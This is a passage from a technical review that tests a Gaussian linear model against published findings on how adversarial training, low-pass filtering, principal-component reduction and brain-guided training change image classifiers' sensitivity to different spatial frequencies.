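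Some models do not fit this pattern. The vision transformer in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* was sensitive to middle and high frequencies on ImageNet. The vision-language model that Wani and colleagues attacked was about equally vulnerable at low and high frequencies, and it also made errors when either range was removed from its input images.

### Why data variance is not enough

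The Gaussian model can include a simple architecture. Suppose the architecture multiplies the input along each principal component by √g, and a linear classifier learns from the result by gradient descent on squared error. Its weights start at zero. If the class signal is weak overall, the effective weight on a component after training for time t is about

(μᵢ/sᵢ)·(1 − exp(−gᵢsᵢt)).

With the architecture included, the weight is at first proportional to gᵢ times the class signal, instead of to the class signal alone. Once the weight reaches the Gaussian weight μᵢ/sᵢ, the architecture no longer affects it. Reaching that value takes time proportional to 1/(gᵢsᵢ), so it takes longest for low-variance directions to which the architecture responds weakly.

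With a two-pixel average and the 1/f² law, g is about 25 times smaller and the variance 49 times smaller for a 14-cycle wave than for a two-cycle wave. The 14-cycle wave's weight would need about 1,200 times as much training to get equally close to its final value. A network could be much less sensitive to fine detail than the Gaussian rule predicts, even if that detail is informative. This might contribute to the large high-frequency margins on ImageNet, although small filters tend to have the opposite effect, and a deep network is not linear.

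Architecture alone does not determine a network's weak frequencies, since those that Maiya and colleagues found in a ResNet-18 changed with the training dataset. Predicting where a network is fragile would require knowing the class signal and the variance along each direction, and how readily the architecture learns that direction.

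## Does adversarial training change deep networks as it changes the Gaussian classifier?

Adversarial training changes convolutional networks much as it changes the Gaussian classifier. It reduces their sensitivity most at high frequencies, where natural images vary least, and can increase it at the lowest frequencies. The match is less clear when researchers measure sensitivity along principal components instead of by frequency. In one such measurement, on small fully connected networks, adversarial training did the opposite of what the Gaussian model predicts.

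### What a robust learner does to the covariance

Theorem 2 of Ilyas and colleagues describes a learner that fits a mean and a covariance to the data while an l2 adversary perturbs each input to make it less probable. The learner recovers the true mean μ but overestimates the covariance:

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²).

λ falls as the adversary's budget grows, so 1/λ measures the adversary's strength. The theorem holds for budgets below some limit. It fixes the average squared length of the perturbations instead of the length of each one, but in high dimensions this makes almost no difference.

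The formula is easier to derive one principal component at a time. Let s be the true variance along the component and σ the variance the learner settles on. As in Theorem 1, the adversary stretches each input's deviation from its class mean, this time by a factor of λσ/(λσ − 1). The learner fits the stretched data, so its estimate has to satisfy

σ = s·(λσ/(λσ − 1))².

The solution is √σ = ½(√s + √(s + 4/λ)), and squaring it gives the theorem's formula. The learned variance exceeds the true variance by between 1/λ and 2/λ in every direction. This excess makes little difference where s is large, but it can be many times s where s is small.

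In the two-feature example, with 1/λ = 0.1, the learned variance of x₁ rises from 1 to 1.19 and that of x₂ from 0.01 to 0.137. The table shows how the classifier changes as the adversary gets stronger. The last two columns give the distance from the class mean to the boundary when only one feature may change.

| 1/λ | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | Accuracy | Distance to boundary | Changing only x₁ | Changing only x₂ |
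|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 92.1% | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | (0.98, 3.82) | 90.2% | 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | (0.84, 0.73) | 86.1% | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| 1 | (0.38, 0.09) | 84.7% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 4.32 |

At 1/λ = 0.1, the classifier's accuracy is six percentage points lower, but the distance to the boundary is four times as large. All of this gain is along x₂. A smaller change in x₁ is now enough to change the answer, because x₂ used to contribute half of the score and now contributes very little.

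The rule from Theorem 2 maximizes the likelihood of the perturbed data, which is slightly different from maximizing accuracy under attack. Dan and colleagues derived the classifier that maximizes accuracy under attack, which has weights μᵢ/(sᵢ + t). *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) extends their proof to classes that are not equally common, which only adds a constant to the score. In the example, under an l2 budget of 0.2, the rule from Theorem 2 with 1/λ = 0.1 is nearly as accurate as the best possible rule (79.4% versus 79.5%).

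### A prediction that does not depend on the class signal

The Gaussian model's prediction for standard networks depends on how fast the class signal μᵢ falls with frequency, which nobody appears to have measured. Its prediction for adversarial training hardly depends on that rate. Adversarial training changes the weight on a component from μᵢ/sᵢ to μᵢ/(sᵢ + t), which multiplies it by sᵢ/(sᵢ + t). This factor depends on the class signal only through t.

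The table gives the weight on a 16-cycle wave relative to a one-cycle wave, assuming that variance falls as f^−2, the class signal falls as f^−a, and t equals the natural variance at four cycles.

| a | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/256 |

In every row, the relative weight on fine detail falls by a factor of 16. The Gaussian model therefore predicts the same kind of change whether a network is most sensitive to high or low frequencies. This makes adversarial training a better test of the model than measurements on standard networks alone.

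### Gains at high frequencies and losses at the lowest

Yin and colleagues made Fourier heat maps for three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. One was trained normally, one adversarially, and one on images with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. The adversarially trained and noise-trained networks were far more robust than the normally trained one at high frequencies, but slightly less robust at the lowest.

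In the Gaussian model, an l2 adversary changes the weights just as added noise does, so adversarial training and training on noisy pictures should have similar effects. The heat maps for the two networks do show the same pattern, although the network trained on noisy pictures was not trained on adversarial perturbations.

The loss at low frequencies was clearer with stronger noise. Yin and colleagues added noise of length 8 to each colour channel, limited to waves with at most one cycle in each direction. This noise shifts a typical pixel value by a quarter of the full range and looks like uneven shading. The standard network's error rate was less than half that of the other two networks. When the noise was at high frequencies, the standard network did much worse than the other two. This matches the two-feature example, where the robust classifier tolerates larger changes in x₂ than the standard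 classifier does, but smaller changes in x₁.

Some ordinary kinds of image damage also consist mainly of low-frequency changes. Fog adds a smooth haze, and a loss of contrast shrinks an image's light and dark areas, which are mostly coarse. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Nicolas Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. In their own tests, averaged over five levels of severity, the cost was smaller for contrast than for fog:

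| Test pictures | Standard training | Training on noisy pictures | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Contrast change | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified pictures by nine percentage points, so the five-point drop for contrast is not evidence of a special weakness. The 17-point drop for fog is better evidence of one. The gains for blur and noise, which mostly affect fine detail, fit the prediction well.

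The contrast result is only loosely connected to the Gaussian model. Reducing contrast shrinks every wave in a picture by the same factor. If a linear classifier ignores average brightness and has a threshold of zero, its score shrinks by that factor too and keeps its sign, so the label stays the same. Any loss of accuracy must therefore come from something the linear model leaves out.

Fog is also an imperfect measure of low-frequency sensitivity. Yin and colleagues trained another network on random noise with the same spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because so much of the content of natural images is at low frequencies. The heat maps and noise tests therefore support the Gaussian prediction more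 directly than the fog and contrast results do.

The row for a = 2 in the table of relative weights also matches the perturbation spectra that Yin and colleagues measured, which were even across frequencies for the standard network and similar to the spectra of natural images for the adversarially trained one. The standard classifier has equal weights, while the robust classifier's weight falls to a sixteenth by 16 cycles, as does the amplitude of natural images. But the value of t was arbitrary, so the match only shows that a single Gaussian model can produce both spectra.

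### Margins after adversarial training

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated their margin measurements on adversarially trained networks. The attacks during training had an l2 budget, as in the Gaussian model.

| Dataset and network | Training budget | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2 | 99.35% | 98.32% | 76.01% |
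| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1 | 93.03% | 82.90% | 54.86% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 76.15% | 57.90% | 35.16% |

On all three datasets, the margins grew most at high frequencies. On ImageNet, typical margins in the highest-frequency blocks went from roughly 10 to more than 1,000. Two valid ImageNet inputs can be at most 388 apart, so changing only the fine detail could hardly ever change the robust network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's margins were nearly uniform, but the robust network's rose steeply with frequency.

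It is not immediately clear why adversarial training on ImageNet moved the boundary even further away in high-frequency directions. The standard network's margins there were already much larger than the training budget of 3, so an adversary confined to those directions could not have reached the boundary.

In the Gaussian model, an adversary with budget ε lowers a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖. Every weight adds to ‖w‖, including weights in bands where the margin is large. If a low-variance direction contributes little to the score, reducing its weight lowers this penalty with little loss of accuracy. In the a = 3 row of the earlier table, for example, the standard classifier already has small weights on fine detail, and adversarial training still cuts them by the largest factor.

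The two-feature example fits less well with the finding by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues that margins are larger overall, with the greatest growth at high frequencies. In the example, a larger margin along x₂ always comes with a smaller one along x₁. A linear classifier has more freedom when blocks contain many waves, and its margins can grow in every block if the weights within each block line up better with the class signal. The results also differ from those of Yin and colleagues because a network may cope worse with random noise along one coarse wave, yet better with the worst combination of coarse waves.

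Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also ran adversarial training on images with their low and high frequencies swapped. They swapped the adversary's constraints too, so it could make the same changes as before. The margins flipped with the data, even on CIFAR-10, and were now largest at low frequencies. Low frequencies vary least in the swapped images, so the boundary again moved furthest away along the low-variance directions. A fixed architectural preference for low frequencies would not have produced this result.

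The architecture still had some influence. The DenseNet-121's accuracy under attack was 42.32% on swapped CIFAR-10 images, compared with 54.86% on ordinary ones, even though the swap loses no information.

### Coarse perturbations with an effect on fine detail

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the perturbations used during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. From the first pass through the data to the fiftieth, nearly all of the perturbations' energy was at low frequencies. Unexpectedly, the margins still grew most at high frequencies.

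They attribute this to how sensitive training is to the exact position of the training examples. Their evidence is the synthetic dataset in which a network used only a small shift of ±ε when ε was above 0.5, but used an alternating pattern along another direction when ε was below 0.2. An adversary who moved each point by 0.3 against the shift could reduce it from 0.5 to 0.2, and so change the margin along the other direction without moving any point in that direction.

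The example shows that such an effect is possible, but the margin changes in the opposite way from CIFAR-10. In the example, hiding the small shift makes the network start to use the other direction, which reduces the margin there. On CIFAR-10, coarse perturbations were associated with larger margins in fine detail.

In another experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 of a trained ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 training pictures with adversarial versions, keeping the correct labels. After a little more training, the decision boundary was much farther from those 100 pictures in the direction of the original perturbations. Its distance from 1,000 unmodified pictures changed far less. Small changes to a few training pictures can therefore move the boundary near them, but this experiment did not test coarse and fine detail separately.

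The Gaussian model offers a simpler explanation. The strongest attack on a linear classifier is proportional to its current weights, and a classifier trained against an adversary from the start never needs large weights on low-variance directions. In the two-feature example, the weights are at first proportional to the class signal, so only 1% of the perturbation's squared length is in x₂. The share is still only 23% for the best robust classifier with a budget of 0.2.

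That small share is enough because the class signal in x₂ is also small. The perturbation shifts x₁ by 0.18 and x₂ by 0.096, which cancels about 18% of the signal in x₁ and 95% of the signal in x₂. In the image version with a = 2, the robust classifier's perturbation is 16 times weaker at 16 cycles than at one cycle. Its energy there is therefore 256 times lower, and a plot would show almost none. But the class signal is 256 times weaker at 16 cycles, so the perturbation cancels a much larger fraction of the signal there than at one cycle.

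The low-frequency training perturbations are therefore compatible with the Gaussian account, which may even predict them. Removing the high-frequency part of every training perturbation could distinguish the two explanations. If that faint part is what makes the high-frequency margins grow, as in the Gaussian model, they should grow much less without it.

### Diffusion models as a comparison

A diffusion model generates images by learning to remove noise from them. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compared the internal features of such a model with those of standard and adversarially trained networks. They kept the diffusion model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They attacked all three systems with PGD and averaged the Fourier amplitudes of the perturbations.

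On CIFAR-10, the perturbations for the standard network had the most high-frequency content. Those for the adversarially trained network and the diffusion features had much less, even though the diffusion model had no adversarial training. The Gaussian account could explain the diffusion result, since a model that learns from noisy images gains little from relying on directions where the noise exceeds the natural variation.

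The contrast was weaker on ImageNet. The standard network was less sensitive to high frequencies than the CIFAR-10 one, and differed from the other two mainly in being more sensitive to middle frequencies. It was a vision transformer, and Chen and colleagues had traced transformers' errors mainly to low and middle frequencies, so adversarial training may have had less high-frequency sensitivity to remove. The ImageNet diffusion model also works on a compressed version of each image, which could affect the spectrum.

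Huang, Chen and Lin scaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows how sensitivity is distributed over frequencies but not how large it is, which also matters for robustness. The diffusion features withstood small perturbations better than the standard network did. Although their spectrum was similar to the adversarially trained network's, they were far less robust than that network against larger perturbations.

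A further test suggests that noise is only part of the explanation. During adversarial training, Huang, Chen and Lin rewarded a classifier for producing features similar to those of a diffusion model. They then replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them. Accuracy under attack fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, and the classifier became more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. In the Gaussian model, training on noisy inputs should make a classifier less sensitive to those frequencies, as it did for the network of Yin and colleagues. But the evidence is indirect, because the test measured a classifier that imitated the noise-trained network's features, not that network itself.

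The same paper looks at low-variance directions inside the networks. The researchers computed the principal components of each robust CIFAR-10 network's final features, kept only the strongest ones, and measured accuracy as they added more. A network given ordinary adversarial training needed 14 components to recover 99% of its original accuracy on unmodified pictures, but was most accurate under attack with only 9. The next few components evidently helped on unmodified pictures but made the network easier to attack, much as x₂ does. This pattern did not hold when training used diffusion-generated pictures and was also guided by diffusion features, where the corresponding numbers were 15 and 23.

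### Principal components instead of frequencies

Frequency only approximates variance, so a more direct test would compare a network's weights with the principal components of its training data. The layers of an ordinary deep network are nonlinear, so its weights are hard to express in terms of pixels. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) avoids this problem by using a deep linearly gated network. Each of the network's many gates opens if a weighted sum of the pixel values exceeds a threshold, and a second part of the network combines the open gates into an answer. Because each gate has one weight per pixel, its weights can be compared with the principal components.

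Rao and colleagues trained fully connected versions of this network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, then took the inner product of each gate's weights with the strongest principal components (12 for MNIST and 15 for Fashion-MNIST). The inner products were larger after standard training than after adversarial training. In the Gaussian model, adversarial training shifts weight towards high-variance components, so the adversarially trained network should have had the larger inner products.

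Several features of the experiment make it hard to treat this as a refutation:

- Rao and colleagues did not divide by the length of the weight vectors, so a network with smaller weights overall would also have smaller inner products.
- The robust MNIST network was a poor classifier. It labelled only 66.4% of unmodified digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for the standard one. A convolutional version reached 97.5% after adversarial training, but the comparison with principal components did not include it.
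- The adversary had an l∞ budget of 0.3, whereas the Gaussian prediction is for an l2 budget.

The use of an l∞ budget could explain the result by itself. An l∞ adversary lowers a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier can keep this penalty low by concentrating its weights on a few informative pixels. The strongest principal components of handwritten digits are spread over many pixels, so such weights would have small inner products with them.

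This would also explain why adversarially trained networks lost much more accuracy than standard ones when Rao and colleagues reduced the input to its strongest principal components. A classifier that can use only components spread over many pixels cannot concentrate its weights, which leaves it more exposed to an l∞ attack.

Rao and colleagues explain this differently. They see robustness and principal component analysis as opposed, because robust networks place their gates' boundaries further from the data, while principal component analysis minimizes the distance between data points and a hyperplane. But a gate's boundary is perpendicular to its weights, so for a boundary through the centre of the data, the typical distance is largest when the weights point along the strongest principal component. Alignment with that component should therefore help a network keep its boundaries far from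 the data.

If adversarial training shifts sensitivity towards waves that vary more, it should raise the correlation between sensitivity and variation. Liu and colleagues measured this correlation on ImageNet photographs, with mixed results. The adversarially trained network had a higher correlation than the standard ResNet-50 for brightness, but a much lower one for both colour channels. The two networks differ in width as well as training, and a correlation within one channel does not show whether the network became less sensitive to colour as a whole.

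## Is ignoring high frequencies enough to make a network robust?

Ignoring high frequencies is not enough to make a network robust. It protects the network against changes in fine detail, but an adversary can usually fool the network with coarser changes. Networks also lose some accuracy when filters remove fine detail from their inputs. Researchers have trained networks to rely on low frequencies, but this did little to make them more robust.

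### What a filter can achieve in theory

A low-pass filter removes all frequencies above a cutoff from an image before the network receives it. Deleting x₂ is the equivalent step in the two-feature example, where it increases the distance to the boundary from 0.20 to 1.00 and lowers accuracy by eight percentage points. If fine detail in images had the same effect as x₂, a filter should remove most of the network's adversarial vulnerability.

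A low-pass filter removes the part of a perturbation above its cutoff, so that part has no effect on the network's answer. An adversary who knows about the filter will therefore confine the whole perturbation to frequencies below the cutoff, and the network's robustness is limited by its margin in those frequencies.

The table applies this to a Gaussian classifier for pictures with frequencies of up to 16 cycles. As before, variance falls as f^−2 and the class signal as f^−a. The figures give the distance from the class mean to the boundary after filtering, relative to the distance without a filter, for the best classifier on the remaining waves. (The calculation takes the number of waves at each frequency to be proportional to f.)

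| a | Keep waves up to 8 cycles | Keep waves up to 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

At a = 1, where fine detail gets much larger weights than coarse structure, the filter does not help. Cutting the range from 16 cycles to 4 makes the weight vector 16 times shorter, but the score at the class mean also becomes 17 times smaller, because the filter removes most of the informative waves. The two-feature example doesn't show this effect because it has only one fine feature. So even if the Gaussian account were completely right, a filter might not make the network robust.

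A filter is also a crude way to change the weights. The robust Gaussian rule shrinks them gradually, by the factor s/(s + t). With a = 2 and t equal to the variance at four cycles, it gives about the same distance to the boundary as the four-cycle filter. It keeps 73% of the squared signal-to-noise ratio, which determines accuracy, compared with 50% for the filter.

### Filters in practice

Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a filter in front of it that kept only waves with up to 7 cycles in each direction, about a fifth of all the waves. Accuracy on unmodified pictures fell from 96.3% to 92.4%, a smaller drop than adversarial training caused. The filter raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 72.7% to 89.3% and on pictures with shot noise from 67.7% to 74.5%, but lowered it on foggy pictures from 90.0% to 81.9%.

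These tests use ordinary image damage, not attacks. Yin and colleagues expected filtering out high frequencies to fail against an adversary, because their standard network was sensitive to noise at nearly every frequency, including fairly low ones. Several groups had proposed JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, as a defence, and Yin and colleagues give the same reason for its failure.

Wang reports that filtering the input stopped most attacks, but attributes this to gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the gradient that attacks such as PGD follow. These attacks can then fail even though damaging perturbations still exist nearby. A fair test has to let the adversary compute the gradient through the filter, which gives a perturbation made of the frequencies the filter passes.

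Wang and colleagues also tried to make the network itself less responsive to fine detail. They had noticed that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had smoother first-layer filters than a standard one, meaning that neighbouring weights were more alike. Smooth filters pass less high-frequency detail, so Wang and colleagues smoothed the filters of trained networks by adding the eight neighbouring weights to each weight. They then attacked the networks with PGD under an l∞ budget.

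| Network | Unmodified pictures | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard, smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Although robust networks have smooth filters, smoothing a network's filters is not enough to make it robust. Smoothing the standard network's first layer lowered its accuracy on unmodified pictures by 22 percentage points, and its accuracy under attack was still below the 10% expected from guessing. Part of the drop on unmodified pictures probably came from changing the first layer without retraining the layers after it. But Wang also tried penalising differences between neighbouring weights during training, which brought only marginal gains.

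A filter can also act on a network's internal features. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, cite earlier methods that filtered the input and lost 4 to 5% in accuracy on unmodified pictures compared with standard adversarial training. Their module instead splits the features inside the network into low and high frequencies, and gives the low part at least as much weight as the high part. They combined it with adversarial training and tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an l∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose from 47.4% to 49.3% for a ResNet-18 and from 51.4% to 51.9% for a larger network. Nearly all of the robustness came from adversarial training, which already reduces sensitivity to fine detail, and this may be why the module added little.

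### Keeping only the leading principal components

A more direct test of the Gaussian account removes low-variance directions instead of high frequencies. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, 2025) reduced pictures to between 100 and 200 principal components and trained a small network on them. They used handwritten digits (784 pixels each) and greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and frogs (1,024 pixels each).

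Keeping more components raised accuracy on unmodified images and slightly lowered it under attack. x₂ produces the same trade-off in the two-feature example. But the effect was small, and the networks remained vulnerable even with most low-variance directions removed. On digits, a one-step attack with an l∞ limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80%, and a limit of 0.2 reduced it to near chance.

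Steunou and colleagues got better results from sparse principal components, in which only about 5% of the pixels have a nonzero weight. With the same number of components, accuracy stayed above 95% at a budget of 0.1 and around 70% at 0.2. Low variance cannot explain this difference, because ordinary principal components capture at least as much variance as sparse ones.

The l∞ budget probably explains much of the sparse components' advantage, since weights spread over many pixels leave a classifier more exposed to an l∞ attack. The sum of the absolute weights determines the damage. For a component of length 1, this sum can reach 28 if the weights cover all 784 pixels, but only about 6 if they cover 39. Sparse components had a smaller advantage under l2 attacks, particularly for small perturbations of digits. Steunou and colleagues compared sparse components with ordinary ones, so their experiment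 does not measure how much ordinary components help compared with using the whole picture.

The l∞ perturbations looked like high-frequency noise spread across the picture, but only the part along the components these networks keep could affect their output. An adversarial perturbation can therefore look like fine detail even when a coarser part of it causes the error.

### Low-frequency attacks on defended networks

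*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) suggested that coarse perturbations might get past denoising defences, which mostly leave low frequencies unchanged. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019), Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested this on the four best defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet pictures. They placed each defence, which cleaned or distorted the picture, in front of the same adversarially trained network.

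They restricted attacks to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of frequency components in each set. Low-frequency attacks always worked best of the four. With an l∞ budget of 16/255, these attacks made the defended networks roughly as vulnerable as an undefended one. The winning defence, a trained denoiser, gave no protection against them. Against undefended networks, low-frequency attacks worked no better than unrestricted ones.

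"Low" frequencies here cover a wide range, since the main comparison kept the coarsest 128 by 128 waves of a 299-pixel picture, which reach almost 64 cycles in each direction. The defences also failed against perturbations that people could see but that didn't stop them recognising the objects, whereas the changes that first drew attention to adversarial examples were invisible.

CIFAR-10 gave a different result. Sharma and colleagues attacked a network trained with PGD, using an l∞ budget of 8/255:

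| Waves available to the adversary, per colour channel | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified pictures) | 12.9% |
| 4 by 4 | 26.5% |
| 8 by 8 | 37.0% |
| 16 by 16 | 46.4% |
| 32 by 32 (all) | 54.6% |

Restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it, so this network was not especially vulnerable to them. But an attack using only the coarsest quarter of the waves still caused about 80% as many extra errors as the full attack, and one using only the coarsest 16 of the 1,024 waves doubled the error rate.

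Sharma and colleagues attribute the contrast to image size, since a 32-pixel-wide image has a much narrower range of frequencies. The training methods also differed. The ImageNet network was trained on perturbations made for other networks, which is a weaker form of adversarial training. These defences are old, and we cannot infer from this result how today's robust ImageNet networks would perform.

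### Training on low-frequency noise

If a network is weak at low frequencies, a natural remedy is to train it on low-frequency noise. The network that Yin and colleagues trained on noise with the spectrum of fog shows how this can go wrong. It became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but did worse than the standard network at every severity of fog:

| Severity of fog | Standard training | Training on fog-like noise |
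|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Random noise is unrelated to the picture, whereas fog also reduces the picture's contrast, so two kinds of damage with the same average spectrum can affect a network differently. A network's sensitivity to each frequency therefore does not fully predict its behaviour, even for ordinary image damage.

### Networks trained to match brain responses

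Sharma and colleagues suggested that networks relying on low frequencies might resist invisible perturbations without adversarial training. In May 2026, Shao and colleagues published an experiment that comes close to testing this. They started with seven networks that were already somewhat robust because they had been trained to make their internal features resemble the brain activity of people looking at pictures. Each network was matched to a different area along the brain's pathway for recognising objects, and matching later areas made networks more robust. Four control networks were trained with either no guidance, random targets, or brain responses to the wrong pictures.

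All the networks were ResNet-18s that sorted ImageNet photographs into 50 classes. To measure robustness, the researchers attacked each network with PGD at seven l∞ budgets, from 1/255 to 7/255, plotted accuracy against budget, and took the area under the curve. To measure frequency reliance, they collected the perturbations that changed a correct answer and calculated the share of their power in each octave.

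They then compared changes in these shares with gains in robustness across ten networks, using the unguided one as the baseline. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the networks ranked in the same order on both measures.

| Cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The more robust networks relied less on the finest detail and more on the coarsest structure and the band from 28 to 56 cycles, where noise had impaired the performance of Subramanian and colleagues' human volunteers. The frequency profiles were much the same for other budgets and attacks.

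These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the shares always add up to 100%. A network that becomes less sensitive to the finest octave will have larger shares in the other octaves, even if nothing else changes. The correlations also can't establish whether the shift in frequencies made the networks robust.

To test this, Shao and colleagues trained new networks in a way that forced them to rely more on certain frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the phases of all waves outside a chosen frequency band. Scrambling keeps each wave's amplitude but moves its stripes to random positions, which destroys edges and shapes. In further tests, they scrambled only the waves inside the chosen band.

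| Frequencies left intact in the altered pictures | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28–56 cycles | Lower, especially with more altered pictures |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies with a gradual cutoff | Similar or slightly higher |
| Either 28–56 cycles or below 3.5 | Lower |
| Everything except 28–56 cycles | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

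The training shifted the networks' reliance towards the intended bands. But when the researchers directly promoted the band with the near-perfect correlation, the networks became less robust. Promoting low frequencies helped a little at best. Shao and colleagues call the gains modest in their results, but in their methods section they describe all the frequency-biased networks as comparable to the baseline or worse.

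The mismatch between frequency reliance and robustness is clearer when both kinds of network start from pretrained weights. One network biased towards low frequencies shifted its reliance about twice as far as the brain-guided networks but was no more robust than any of them. Another shifted about four times as far, yet only matched the robustness of a brain-guided network that had barely shifted towards low frequencies. Filtering the training pictures instead of scrambling them produced less precise shifts and did not improve robustness.

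Scrambling a frequency band usefully tests the Gaussian account because it weakens the band's class signal without reducing its power. The equivalent in the two-feature example is to give x₂ a random sign in half of the training examples. The best linear classifier's weight on x₂ then falls from 10 to about 3, and the distance from ordinary inputs to the boundary roughly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.42. The gains in real networks look small next to this, although the two robustness measures are not directly comparable. Fine detail probably accounts for only part of these networks' fragility.

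Shao and colleagues also tested whether the frequency-biased networks had become more like the brain. They measured the distances between 1,000 pictures in each network's features and compared the pattern of distances with brain recordings. Most of the networks were no more similar to the brain than the baseline. The researchers suggest that a frequency bias guides where a network finds information but not what it extracts, and that brain guidance works by changing how the network arranges its classes.

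Their experiment changed only the training images, so building a bias toward low frequencies into the architecture might work better. They cite an earlier study in which a fixed low-pass layer improved robustness, but note that such a layer also changes the gradients the attack uses, which again raises the problem of gradient masking.

### What robust networks accept as a class

Another way to study what a network responds to is to look at inputs that it confidently assigns to a class. Salvatore and colleagues applied their method of adjusting random noise, described earlier, to 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from a standard one to some of the most robust available.

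For the standard network, the resulting inputs had a flat power spectrum, like white noise. For more robust networks, the spectrum fell more steeply with frequency, but never as steeply as in real pictures. The starting noise again explains part of the difference. A fragile network becomes confident after a small change to that noise, but a robust one needs a larger change, which evidently contains more coarse structure.

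The inputs also varied in fewer ways as robustness increased. Salvatore and colleagues measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal components. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero. It fell from the 3,060 mentioned earlier to about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above the 10 or so for real pictures.

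Yet these inputs varied in directions largely unrelated to those in which real pictures vary. The researchers compared the principal components that account for 90% of the variance in real pictures with the same number of leading components from the generated inputs. The overlap was at chance level for standard networks and only slightly above it for the most robust ones.

This is surprising if one considers only frequency. A steep spectrum normally makes coarse waves the leading components, so the two sets should overlap. This may be because inputs for the same class share a coarse pattern, which adds to their power spectrum but not to their variance. Whatever the reason, a network can move towards the spectrum of natural images without learning how those images vary.

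For a network that kept 71% accuracy under attack, a few of the generated inputs were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, and these classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140. For a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the inputs for every class still looked like noise. These are correlations across existing networks, so they don't show whether reducing the number of dimensions would itself make a network robust.

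### Necessary, sufficient or a by-product?

Relying on low frequencies is not enough to make a network robust. Changes to the finest detail could hardly ever fool the adversarially trained ImageNet network of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, but an attack still lowered its accuracy by 23 percentage points. Most of that drop must have come from coarser changes.

Ignoring high frequencies isn't necessary for robustness on every kind of image, either. Adversarial training still made a network fairly robust on CIFAR-10 images whose low and high frequencies had been swapped, although the network's largest margins were at low frequencies.

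A robust network needs an adequate margin at every frequency, because a perturbation confined to one band can change the answer. If standard training has left a small margin in fine detail, the network has to become less sensitive to that detail. In natural images this usually reduces accuracy only slightly, since coarse structure carries much of the same information, and the network ends up relying more on low frequencies. This reliance is therefore mainly a by-product of becoming robust on images with a spectrum like that of natural images.
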